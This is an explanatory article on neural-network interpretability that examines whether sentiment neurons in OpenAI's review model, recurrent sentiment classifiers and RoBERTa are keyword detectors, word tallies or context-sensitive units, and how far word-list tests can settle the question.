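# Word-list tests of whether a sentiment neuron is a keyword detector

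## Neurons, keywords and the two kinds of word list

A language model is a neural network that predicts words in text. A neuron is one of its smallest working parts and outputs a single number, its activation, at each position in the text. Researchers who try to explain how language models work often look for neurons with a recognisable function. Some neurons have high activations on reviews that praise a film and low ones on reviews that condemn it. The obvious name for these is "sentiment neurons", but that may overstate what they detect. Positive reviews contain the word "great" more often than negative reviews do, so a neuron that responded only to "great" would also have higher activations on positive reviews.

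A common way to test whether a sentiment neuron is a keyword detector is to make two lists of words. One contains the words whose vectors in the model are closest in direction to the neuron's weights. The other contains the words on which the neuron is most active on average. If the lists are full of words like "great", "wonderful" and "superb", the neuron looks like a detector of those words. If the words look random, the neuron seems to respond to something less superficial. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) concluded from two such lists that the sentiment neuron they had found in the model RoBERTa does not select for keywords. Whether the lists support that conclusion depends on what each one measures.

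### From a word to an activation

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Great" is usually one token, while a rare surname may become three or four. Every token w in the model's vocabulary has an input embedding e_w, a fixed vector of numbers that the model learned in training. At the bottom of the model, the state at each position is little more than the embedding of the token there.

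The layers above then change that state. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, so the state at "great" can depend on a nearby "not". The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of this second part.

Write x for the vector that enters the feed-forward part at one position. Neuron i has input weights K_i, a vector of the same length as x, and a bias b_i, which is a single number. Its activation is

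a_i = f(x·K_i + b_i)

Here x·K_i is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and f is a fixed function that leaves large positive values roughly unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or something close to it. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example with the input (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01) and no bias, where the activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666.

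The neuron also has a second vector, its output weights V_i. It adds a_i V_i to the model's state, where a_i is its activation, so a high activation moves the state far in the direction V_i and an activation near zero barely changes it. The layer's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, plus a constant.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) describes K_i as a key and V_i as a value. It found that keys correlate with patterns in the training text, and that values favour particular output tokens, which in the upper layers are often those likely to follow the pattern. Lower layers mostly captured shallow patterns and upper layers more semantic ones, so a single model could plausibly contain both detectors of "great" and neurons that track the overall sentiment of a review. BERT-base, the model tested in *Knowledge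 Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021), has room for both, with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons, or 36,864 in all.

For the word lists, the most important fact is that x is not the same as e_w. By the time the state reaches a feed-forward layer, it contains some information about both the token and its context, and a neuron's weights may respond to either.

### Three hypotheses about one neuron

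Suppose a neuron is reliably higher on positive reviews. At least three kinds of unit would behave that way.

A keyword detector is a neuron whose activation depends only on whether the current token belongs to a small set, whatever the context. Its average activation is higher over a positive review than a negative one because the positive review contains more tokens from the set.

A bag-of-words unit has an activation that depends on which words have occurred so far, but not on their order or grammar. It behaves like a running tally, in which "great" adds something, "dull" subtracts something, and the total is still there several words later. (RoBERTa processes the whole text at once, so there the tally could include later words too.)

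A contextual sentiment neuron follows the attitude that the passage expresses, through negation and also where nobody uses an emotive word.

Three short texts pull the hypotheses apart. The last column is a damning sentence with no emotive vocabulary in it.

| Hypothesis | "great", in plain praise | "not great" | "Half the audience had left by the interval" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword detector | high at "great", back to normal at the next word | just as high at "great" | no response |
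| Bag-of-words unit | high from "great" onwards | still high, perhaps a little lower because "not" counts against a film | little or no response, unless "left" happens to count against a film |
| Contextual sentiment neuron | high | low | low by the end |

A bag-of-words unit is harder to rule out because it can pass a casual negation test. The word "not" is somewhat more frequent in complaints, so the unit can give it a small negative weight. A stricter test keeps the same words but changes their order. "Great, not dull" and "dull, not great" contain the same three words, so a bag-of-words unit must end on the same value for both, while a contextual sentiment neuron should end high on the first and low on the second.

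A real neuron may not fit any of these descriptions exactly. For example, one that mostly tallies words may also respond somewhat to "not" directly before an adjective. The hypotheses are still useful reference points because each makes a testable prediction.

### The two lists, by formula

The cosine list needs no text at all, only the model's weights. For every token w in the vocabulary it takes

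cos(e_w, K_i) = (e_w·K_i) / (‖e_w‖ ‖K_i‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the token's embedding and the neuron's input weights. The value is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The analyst sorts the vocabulary by this number and prints the top and the bottom, usually about ten tokens each. The bottom deserves as much attention as the top, because a neuron can signal praise by going quiet on everything else.

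The average-activation list does need text. The analyst runs a corpus through the model, records a_i at every position and computes for each token w

mean activation of w = (1/n_w) × (sum of a_i over the n_w positions where w stands)

and again sorts. This number takes in the bias, the function f and everything that attention has brought to the position. It also takes in the corpus.

A toy example shows how much the two kinds of word list can differ. Take a neuron with K = (1, 0, 2), no bias, and an f that turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose that attention has already computed the passage's verdict on a film and stores it in the third coordinate, adding (0, 0, 2) to the state at every word of a passage that praises the film and (0, 0, −2) at every word of one that condemns it. The input x is the word's embedding plus this addition. The verdict then contributes 4 or −4 to the sum inside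 f, while the embeddings of the five words below contribute between −2 and 2. Each word occurs four times in the corpus. "Great" occurs once in praise and three times in complaints such as "not great", while all four occurrences of "ending" are in praise.

| Word | Embedding | Cosine with K | Activation in praise | Activation in criticism | Occurrences in praise | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
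| great | (2, 1, 0) | 0.40 | 6 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 1.5 |
| the | (1, 2, 0) | 0.20 | 5 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2.5 |
| film | (0, 2, 0) | 0.00 | 4 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2.0 |
| ending | (−1, 2, 0) | −0.20 | 3 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 3.0 |
| awful | (−2, 1, 0) | −0.40 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |

The neuron is by construction a contextual sentiment neuron. It is active on all five words in praise and on none of them in criticism. Both word lists are misleading about this. The cosine list has "great" at the top and "awful" at the bottom, as one would expect of a keyword detector, because it reflects only the smaller of the two things that drive the neuron. The average-activation list starts with "ending" and "the" and has "great" fourth out of five, but its order depends partly on who happened to mention endings. If all four uses of "great" had been sincere, its mean would have been 6 and it would have led both lists, even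 though the neuron was the same.

Even the choice of the mean affects the list. Wang and colleagues credit the average-activation list to *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), but that paper's method takes a unit's maximum activation over a sentence and scores how well it separates sentences that contain a concept from sentences that do not. Sorting the toy words by their maximum activation gives 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, the same order as the cosine list.

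In real models, a rare token's mean activation may also rest on only a handful of occurrences, and the state at a word in the higher layers may be far from the word's embedding. Even if both lists worked perfectly, the absence of sentiment words from both would be evidence against a keyword detector but not against a bag-of-words unit. A bag-of-words unit keeps a tally that stays high on "the" and "film" well after "great" has appeared, so its average-activation list can be as free of sentiment words as that of a contextual sentiment neuron.

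### Earlier lists of top words

Researchers have long studied neural networks by asking which input makes a unit respond most strongly. Feucht and Bau trace one version of this method to Dumitru Erhan's 2009 work on image models. For language models, the answer is naturally a list of words. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) printed three such lists for an English–French translation model in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a state from each word to the next. A neuron in their paper is one dimension of that state.

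| Neuron | Top ten words |
|---|---|
| 1925, months | August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December |
| 1960, negation | no, No, not, nothing, nor, neither, or, none, whether, appeal |
| 1590, numbers | 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49 |

These lists are persuasive but a little untidy. "Presidential" ranks sixth in the list of months, ahead of April, while March, June and November are missing. The list of negations includes "whether" and "appeal", which are not negations. These stray words may be partly due to the training text, which came from United Nations documents, but Dalvi and colleagues do not discuss them. They describe the lists as the top words that activate a given neuron and do not give a formula for the ranking.

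Besides compiling the word lists, they trained a simple classifier to predict a property from all the activations, and took the neurons with the largest weights to be the ones that matter for that property. They then checked the rankings by silencing neurons. A part-of-speech classifier for English scored 93.5% with every neuron, 69.8% with only the top tenth, and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. The word list here illustrates a finding that rests on other measurements. The finding is also a positive one, since the months are visible in the list. It is harder to use a list to show that a neuron is *not* about certain words, because words can be absent for many reasons. Even the negation list leaves open whether neuron 1960 responds to the word "not" or to being inside a negated clause.

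Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, had kept more of the surrounding text. They trained a network on image captions, with one pathway that predicts features of the picture and another that predicts the next word. They ran every caption of a validation set through it word by word, stored the activation of every unit at every step, and sorted the steps for each unit by activation. They then printed the short phrases that ended at the highest activations. For one unit in the picture pathway, these included "and a laptop", "cables on it", "camera parts and", "and cables on" and "cords and cables". The theme is home electronics. A list of single words would have kept only the last word of each phrase: "laptop", "it", "and", "on" and "cables". Only "laptop" and "cables" still fit the theme, and the other three look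 like noise.

This is the same effect as with "ending" and "the" in the toy example, but in a trained network. A unit with an obvious subject can therefore produce a bland word list.

Ranking contexts by a neuron's activation has limits even when the contexts are longer. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) class this method as "concept search", in which a person sorts inputs by a neuron's activation and names what the top ones share. They point out that the effort required limits how many neurons anyone can examine, and that examining each neuron separately misses groups that represent something jointly. The corpus also limits what the rankings can reveal. In one case from the survey, ranked contexts had suggested a neuron for horse racing, but when other researchers generated new sentences to maximize its activation, they found that it responded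 to racing in general.

### Why researchers still study single neurons

Much interpretability research has moved away from neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and a single concept may be spread over many neurons. A popular substitute is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active parts. Researchers treat each part, or feature, as a candidate concept. Testing a neuron with a word list would hardly matter if features had made neurons obsolete.

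*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think they have not. Arora and colleagues tested grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and they measured the gap between the two scores. They estimated how much of the gap each neuron accounts for, kept the neurons with the largest shares and fixed all the others at their average activation. They define a good circuit as a small set of units that preserves the gap when everything else is fixed in this way, and whose own removal destroys it. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both criteria, matching sparse autoencoder features.

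Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the feed-forward layer, where the contributions a_i V_i of all the neurons are already added together. Using the activations a_i instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's share closed the rest of the gap.

A small circuit can still be hard to read. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they ask for better automatic descriptions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) addresses readability more directly, and its title states its conclusion.

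Some single neurons have a large and intelligible effect. Arora and colleagues turned one neuron in layer 23 up and down on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" This alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. The automatic description of this neuron is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Its word on an average-activation list would be "is", but "is" might not make the list, because most uses of the word in any corpus have nothing to do with capitals and would lower the average.

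## The sentiment unit in OpenAI's review model

The best-known sentiment neuron is in an LSTM rather than a transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They found that one of its 4,096 units could classify film reviews as positive or negative almost as well as all the units together. Other researchers have since run tests on the same model and similar networks that are relevant to whether such a unit detects keywords, tallies words or follows the attitude of a passage.

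### How Radford and colleagues found the unit

The network trained on 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion characters, without any sentiment labels. One pass through the data took a month on four graphics processors.

In a standard LSTM (OpenAI used a variant), the update of a unit's value at each character is

c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t u_t

Here c_t is the unit's value after character t, and u_t is the new content that could be added. The factors f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old value is kept and how much of the new content is added. If f_t stays close to 1, the unit can hold a running total for a long time, as a bag-of-words unit must. But u_t, f_t and i_t depend on the state of the whole network, so the design also allows a unit in which "good" has a different effect after "not".

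To classify a text, Radford and colleagues ran it through the network and took the values of all 4,096 units after the last character. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results, using a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The classifier needed few units, and one of them had a very large weight. Chada (2017) gives that unit's index as 2388 in *Sentiment Neuron*, an informal analysis of the released model.

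On IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% when all the units were used. The conference version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* adds a second trained model, whose best single unit reached 92.42%. The first unit's accuracy is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

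These figures already rule out a strict keyword detector. The classifier used the unit's value only once, at the end of the text, and every text ended with a space. A unit that depended only on the current character would have had the same value for every review. A unit that responded only to the last complete word would have worked only for reviews that ended with a word that showed sentiment. Unit 2388 must therefore retain information from earlier in the review.

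It is harder to tell from accuracy whether the unit does more than tally words. Chada classified Yelp reviews by the sign of the unit alone, with no training, and got about 93.67% right. The bag-of-words classifier that Radford and colleagues used for comparison scored 93.66%. On IMDB the unit beat the bag-of-words result they cite by over three points, but a tally based on 82 million reviews might simply have better weights for each word.

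Radford and colleagues also generated text while holding the unit at 1 or −1. At 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples still contained praise, which the researchers suggest may be because the training data has more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. Chada fixed the unit to positive and started a review with the negative-sounding "I can't", but the model continued with "wait to try the other flavors".

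Steering shows that the unit affects the output, but it is weak evidence about what the unit responds to, because the experimenter has overridden its normal response. A tally of positive and negative words would also help predict the rest of a review, since someone who has written "great" will probably go on praising the product. Steering should therefore work whether the unit is a bag-of-words unit or a contextual sentiment neuron.

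### The trace from character to character

OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) shows a review with each character coloured by the unit's value at that point. The value changes most at strongly emotive words such as "best" and "horrendous". All three hypotheses predict a jump at "best" in plain praise, so these jumps are not evidence for one over another.

In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the unit's value falls after "lost" and falls further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral. Chada noticed the same pattern in his own plots of Yelp reviews, where the major updates typically came after a full stop.

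The late fall in the unit's activation is evidence that it is a contextual sentiment neuron, which can respond to the meaning of a sentence once the sentence is complete. A keyword detector would not respond to "in the film", because the phrase contains no sentiment words. A bag-of-words unit could respond to the full stop, but its activation would change by the same amount each time, so it could not fall at the end of a complaint and rise at the end of praise.

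The bag-of-words hypothesis could still explain why the jump comes late. Other units might tally the words within a sentence and pass on the total at the full stop, without the network using any grammar. Rearranging the words before the full stop and checking whether the jump changes would test this, but neither OpenAI nor Chada reports such a test.

Transformers also seem to collect sentiment at punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found summaries of sentiment at commas. The attention heads that use these summaries overlap only partly with those that process the emotive phrases themselves, so the comma probably does more than let the model attend to the emotive words again.

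Chada's other examples are mixed. The unit moved in the negative direction at "not a good", and isolated words like "expensive" barely moved it in a favourable review. This suggests that the unit uses context, although a word tally that gives "not" a negative weight might behave similarly. But the unit also responded to sarcasm as if it were praise, as would be expected of a bag-of-words unit, and it remained positive in one review despite several clearly negative phrases. These examples come from a handful of plots, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

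Words for this unit should be ranked by how much its value changes when they appear, which should put "best" and "horrendous" near opposite ends of the list. A cosine list would not help much because the network's input embeddings represent single characters, so it would rank letters and punctuation marks. A list of words by average activation is possible, but it would not help much either, because the unit's value at "film" depends heavily on the preceding text.

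### What happens without the unit

Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that this one unit contains almost all the sentiment information the model retains. Donnelly and Roegiest disputed this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They trained classifiers on all of the released model's units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on every unit except that one. Their datasets were SST (single sentences from film reviews), MR (short film reviews), CR (product reviews) and IMDB.

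| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |

Leaving out the unit lowered the score by less than one percentage point on three datasets and slightly raised it on SST. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained an SST classifier on each. Most of these classifiers scored higher than the sentiment unit, whose 88.52% was in the lower tail of the distribution.

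So a good deal of sentiment information is available elsewhere in the network. But the experiment only withheld the unit's value from the classifier. The unit still operated while the model processed each review and could influence the other units, some of which may have carried copies of the same information. It is still impressive that one number comes close to a typical set of a hundred.

These results concern where the sentiment information is. They don't show whether it is a tally of words or a judgment about the whole passage, since either could be copied just as widely. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the model and again found a strongly predictive unit, but with the opposite sign, so it was high for negative reviews.

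### The appended-word attack

Donnelly and Roegiest also tested how far a single keyword could mislead a classifier. They added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review and measured accuracy again, then did the same with "Terrible". One classifier used the final state, meaning the value of every unit after the last character, as Radford and colleagues had done. Another used the average value of every unit over the whole text.

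| Dataset and words added | Final state: original | + "Wonderful" | + "Terrible" | Average state: original | + "Wonderful" | + "Terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, one | 91.76% | 52.17% | 72.16% | 88.03% | 89.13% | 89.02% |
| MR, one | 87.52% | 57.22% | 59.52% | 82.97% | 82.88% | 83.63% |
| CR, one | 91.38% | 77.06% | 48.01% | 89.52% | 90.05% | 90.98% |
| IMDB, one | 92.28% | 91.16% | 90.69% | 92.82% | 92.87% | 92.91% |
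| IMDB, ten | 92.28% | 50.30% | 53.17% | 92.82% | 89.73% | 92.68% |

On SST, "Wonderful" cut the final-state classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%, little better than chance, presumably because the classifier labelled nearly everything as positive. "Terrible" lowered accuracy less than "Wonderful" on SST, to 72.16%, but more on the product reviews.

The attack does not show that the sentiment unit is a keyword detector. It targeted classifiers that used all 4,096 units, and Donnelly and Roegiest do not report how the sentiment unit alone responded, so the appended word may have changed the classifier's output mostly through other units. Even if the sentiment unit did change sharply, a contextual sentiment neuron might well do the same, because "Wonderful" at the end of a review is a one-word verdict.

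The IMDB results are evidence against the keyword explanation. These reviews are about ten times as long as the others, and adding one word reduced accuracy by less than two points. It took ten added words to reduce accuracy to around 50%. If only the last word mattered, the length of the preceding text would make no difference. The unit seems instead to accumulate evidence across the text, with extra weight on recent words. Radford and colleagues had suspected that their model focuses on the last few sentences of a long document.

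Averaging the states kept accuracy near 89% on SST, but the average state may not represent the review's meaning any better. "Wonderful" is only nine characters long, so it contributes a small share of the average, even if the units respond strongly to it.

Even without an attack, both methods misclassified some of the same reviews. These shared errors made up between 30% and 40% of the misclassified examples, and those that Donnelly and Roegiest inspected tended to express their sentiment less obviously. One describes a film as the result of putting Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and others into a blender. Errors like this suggest that the model uses a limited amount of context.

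### Recurrent networks that tally words

Networks trained to classify sentiment provide more direct evidence on the bag-of-words hypothesis. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied four types of recurrent network on Yelp, IMDB and SST. They analysed the state of the whole network as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, rather than looking for one interpretable unit.

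They searched for states that would barely change if no more words arrived. These states lay roughly along a line. Positive words pushed the network's state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The network's prediction depended on the state's position along the line at the end of the review.

Close to the line, a linear approximation describes the effect of each word. A word with vector x immediately pushes the state by J_inp x, where the matrix J_inp measures how sensitive the state is to its input. Each later word multiplies the part of that push along the line by a factor λ, so λ^k of it remains after k words. After 175 words, the average length of a Yelp review, about 17% remains if λ = 0.99 and about 84% if λ = 0.999. The slowest direction in the Yelp network lasted for roughly 1,000 words, which corresponds to λ = 0.999. A word near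 the start therefore counts for almost as much as one near the end, and the final position is approximately the sum of all the pushes, which is a bag-of-words tally.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the key activity in nearly all cases as "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used". They add that the networks must do more than this, because the best one on Yelp scored 95.84% and a bag-of-words classifier scored 93.37%, though none of their networks beat the bag of words on IMDB. The line attractor remains a standard account, and *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives it as the typical mechanism for two classes, with N − 1 dimensions replacing the line when there are N classes.

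In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review and found that their best network's accuracy fell by about four points, to near the bag-of-words level. The network therefore used word order, though most of its accuracy did not depend on it.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced the difference to modifiers such as "not" and "extremely". These words push the state sideways, off the line, which temporarily changes the effect of the words that follow. After "not", positive words push less strongly towards the positive end or even the other way, and negative words become more positive. After "extremely", both kinds push harder. The state returns to the line within about five to ten words, which limits how far the negation reaches. When they removed the sideways movement at every step, the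 network lost about as much accuracy as it did from shuffling.

They also built these effects into a bag-of-words classifier by letting 400 modifier words temporarily change the weights of the words after them and by adding similar adjustments for the beginning and end of a review. This raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the network's 95.84%. By contrast, the simplest type of recurrent network was in practice a bag-of-words classifier, although its design can in principle take account of word order. It barely distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome", and shuffling the words made no difference to it.

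*Beyond Word Importance* (2018) had already found signs of a negation mechanism in an LSTM trained on SST. It estimated how much a phrase like "isn't a bad film" contributes to the prediction, then subtracted the separate contributions of the negation and the phrase it negates. This would leave nothing if the model only added up the contributions of its parts, but the remainders differed clearly between negations with a positive meaning and those with a negative one.

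Unlike OpenAI's model, these networks processed words instead of characters and learned from sentiment labels. Their line is a direction in the whole state and need not match any single unit. These differences are important, but the networks still make it most plausible that unit 2388 mostly keeps a tally, with local corrections for words like "not". The end-of-sentence jumps may be part of those corrections or a separate effect.

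The 2020 study also suggests why the appended-word attack worked. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that an emotive word has a large effect on the prediction at first, and that this effect shrinks to its lasting value over about 50 words. A word at the very end of a review still has its full initial effect when the classifier makes its prediction. If OpenAI's network behaves similarly, a single "Wonderful" at the end could outweigh a short sentence even if no unit is a keyword detector.

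Single neurons can also respond to combinations of words. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes a neuron in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer, that is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "do not hesitate". An average-activation list might well include "hesitate", but it would not show that the neuron's response depends on the "not".

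## The sentiment neuron in RoBERTa and its word lists

In OpenAI's review model, researchers could take the sentiment unit's value after the last character of a text. RoBERTa, a transformer from 2019, computes a separate vector for each position instead of a final state, so a neuron has one activation per position. To find sentiment neurons in RoBERTa, Wang and colleagues chose to measure activations at positions in front of the review, which contain no words.

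### From soft prompts to skill neurons

Prompt tuning adapts a model to a task without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues placed 127 trainable vectors, called soft prompts, between a blank and the review. The model scores "Positive" and "Negative" as words to fill the blank, and training adjusts only the soft prompts until the correct word usually scores higher. RoBERTa's attention works in both directions, so the state at a soft prompt can reflect the whole review that follows it.

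They used RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters and as many feed-forward neurons as BERT-base. For SST-2, they trained on 53,879 labelled sentences from film reviews and held back another 13,470. They trained five times, each with different starting vectors and data order, which produced five groups of 127 soft prompts.

Next they treated each neuron as a classifier, one soft prompt at a time. Write a(N, p, x) for the activation of neuron N at soft prompt p when the review is x. The neuron's baseline at that prompt is its average over the training reviews:

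a_bsl(N, p) = (1/|D_train|) × (sum of a(N, p, x) over all training reviews x)

The classifier labels a review positive if a(N, p, x) is above the baseline and negative otherwise. Acc(N, p) is the share of held-back reviews that it labels correctly. A neuron that is high on criticism and low on praise would have a very poor accuracy by this rule, although it is just as informative as one that works the other way round. The predictivity of a neuron at a soft prompt therefore counts both directions:

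Pred(N, p) = max(Acc(N, p), 1 − Acc(N, p))

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.4 at some soft prompt and is usually below 0.4 when the review is favourable. If a rule labels reviews favourable when the activation is above 0.4 and unfavourable otherwise, and gets only 9% of them right, the neuron's predictivity there is 91%, because reversing the rule would get the other 91% right.

For each of the five groups, Wang and colleagues kept the neuron's score at its best soft prompt. The final predictivity is the average of these five scores:

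Pred(N) = (1/5) × (sum over the five groups of the highest Pred(N, p) in the group)

The top neurons in this ranking are the skill neurons for the task. The activation of the best one at a single position predicted sentiment about as well as the whole model with prompt tuning. On SST-2, the best neuron scored 91.6% and the model 91.8%. On IMDB, the best neuron scored 92.0% and the model 91.6%.

The best neuron's score must be slightly inflated, because the same held-out reviews were used both to select it from so many neurons and positions and to score it. The effect is probably small, since the best neuron in an untrained copy of RoBERTa, chosen from just as many, reached only 52.8% on SST-2.

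Where the activation is measured matters much more. When Wang and colleagues scored neurons by their average or maximum activation over the words of the review, they found hardly any that were highly predictive. They leave the reason to future work, but the result means that the neurons' sentiment signal is strong at certain soft prompts and much weaker at the words. An average-activation list uses only the activations at words.

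### What the soft prompts already rule out

The same trained soft prompt vector precedes every review. A strict keyword detector would therefore have the same activation at that position for every review, and its predictivity would be near 50%. The neuron's predictivity is 91.6%, which rules out a strict keyword detector without the need for a word list. The same argument applies to OpenAI's review model, where every text ended with a space.

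The neuron could still be a bag-of-words unit. Attention could collect traces of "great" and "dull" from across the review and add them up at the soft prompt, where the neuron would compare the sum with a threshold. The neuron would then depend heavily on keywords without ever responding to one at the keyword's own position. Comparing the 91.6% with the score of a simple word-counting classifier on the same sentences might help settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a score.

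Training favors any soft prompt that helps the model choose the right label, including one that makes attention concentrate on emotive words. The neuron's high score therefore depends on the prompt as well as the neuron.

### The four lists for SST-2

Wang and colleagues wanted to show that their neurons encode a skill, such as telling praise from criticism. Earlier work had found transformer neurons that activate on particular words or concepts, and such a neuron could predict sentiment labels without encoding the more general skill. To rule this out, they printed the two kinds of word list for each task's top skill neuron, with the ten highest and ten lowest entries.

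For the cosine list, they do not specify whether they compared the word embeddings with the neuron's input weights or its output weights. For the average-activation list, they leave out the corpus, the minimum number of occurrences for a word and whether the soft prompts were in place during the count. These are the lists for SST-2:

| List | End | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Top | AGES, GES, ITIES, ause, UNCH, AGE, ORK, STE, TING, FE |
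| Cosine | Bottom | sham, Nicol, bogus, Rox, Nay, contro, guy, uneven, arbitrarily, unnatural |
| Average activation | Top | starters, village, oster, iddled, af, mafia, aley, tired, dep, ophobic |
| Average activation | Bottom | official, repression, illegal, called, ensible, regime, abusers, should, creation, refuse |

Wang and colleagues conclude that these words "do not convey sentiments" and take this to demonstrate that the skill neurons do not come from keyword selectivity. They are more cautious elsewhere. In the introduction they write that skill neurons "typically" do not select for keywords, and in the appendix they use "generally" when describing the words for the other tasks.

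Many of the entries are pieces of words, such as "iddled" and "ophobic", which makes the lists look more random than lists of whole words would. Nine of the top ten tokens in the cosine list are in capitals, so they share a typographical pattern. "Sham" and "bogus" are at the bottom of the same list, and these negative words seem to conflict with the claim that the listed words carry no sentiment.

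It is also unclear whether words of praise should appear at the top or the bottom of the word lists. Predictivity counts both directions, so the most predictive neuron could be high on positive reviews or on negative ones, and in the second case praise would belong at the bottom. The paper includes a histogram of one SST-2 neuron that is high on positive reviews, but doesn't identify it as the neuron in the word lists.

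### The lists for topics

The same check on topic classification is a useful comparison because sports and business news differ so much in vocabulary. Wang and colleagues kept only the business and sports labels from AG News, a set of news articles, and the company and athlete labels from DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. The best single neuron scored 98.9% on AG News and 99.8% on DBpedia.

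| Task | List | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Cosine | aukee, erity, lambda, ropolitan, roxy, LAN, ylon, incinn, oslav, coni | Gross, Villa, Uri, ende, Summary, Gallup, Temp, Rog, RP, Ram |
| AG News | Average activation | fight, desert, Merge, Mail, Mid, Rankings, istic, **, berries, Pen | ETS, 107, Line, 106, observers, Ranked, EB, ido, Bass, alf |
| DBpedia | Cosine | ming, umbered, hind, utter, pepper, scr, increment, usher, empt, atmospheric | Chron, kan, Div, Case, Thread, Role, Crash, Mode, Tank, Apps |
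| DBpedia | Average activation | Bubble, mailed, Ari, razen, Perspective, ogical, Gin, Disney, icons, Huang | Jacob, Boss, Dad, trough, Shiny, carn, Gravity, toolbar, Sword, temple |

The paper's only comment is that the words for these and the other tasks generally give no clue to solving them. This is mostly true. A reader could connect "aukee" and "incinn" with the baseball teams of Milwaukee and Cincinnati, or "Gross" and "Merge" with business, but would not guess the tasks from the lists. On AG News, "Rankings" is near the top by average activation and "Ranked" is near the bottom, which is hard to explain if the ranking follows meaning.

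These lists cast doubt on the inference from SST-2. A neuron that separates sport from business articles with 98.9% accuracy almost certainly depends on words like "coach" and "shares", since such words are the most obvious difference between the two. Yet the lists contain neither word, nor anything much like them. If a topic neuron's lists can omit words it depends on, the absence of "great" and "awful" from the SST-2 lists is weak evidence that the sentiment neuron does not depend on them.

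Some lists have a clearer pattern. For QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the bottom of the cosine list is almost entirely three-digit numbers, including 314, 223, 313 and 234. Some questions have numerical answers, so this pattern might be weakly related to the task, or it might only reflect the similarity of these numbers' embeddings.

### The sources of the two checks

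Wang and colleagues credit the cosine list to *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* and the average-activation list to *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. Neither paper uses the list credited to it to describe a neuron.

Dai and colleagues were looking for neurons that store facts. They gave BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is", and measured how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. If ā is the neuron's normal activation and P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to a, the contribution is

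Attr = ā × (integral of P′(αā) for α from 0 to 1)

where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. Since only this one neuron changes, the formula is equal to P(ā) − P(0), the probability gained by having the neuron on instead of off. In practice Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept neurons whose contribution was above 0.3 times the largest one, and then only those that passed this threshold for more than half of the different wordings of the same fact. About six neurons per fact remained on average. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 37.03% on average, and that of the answer to an unrelated question by 0.39%.

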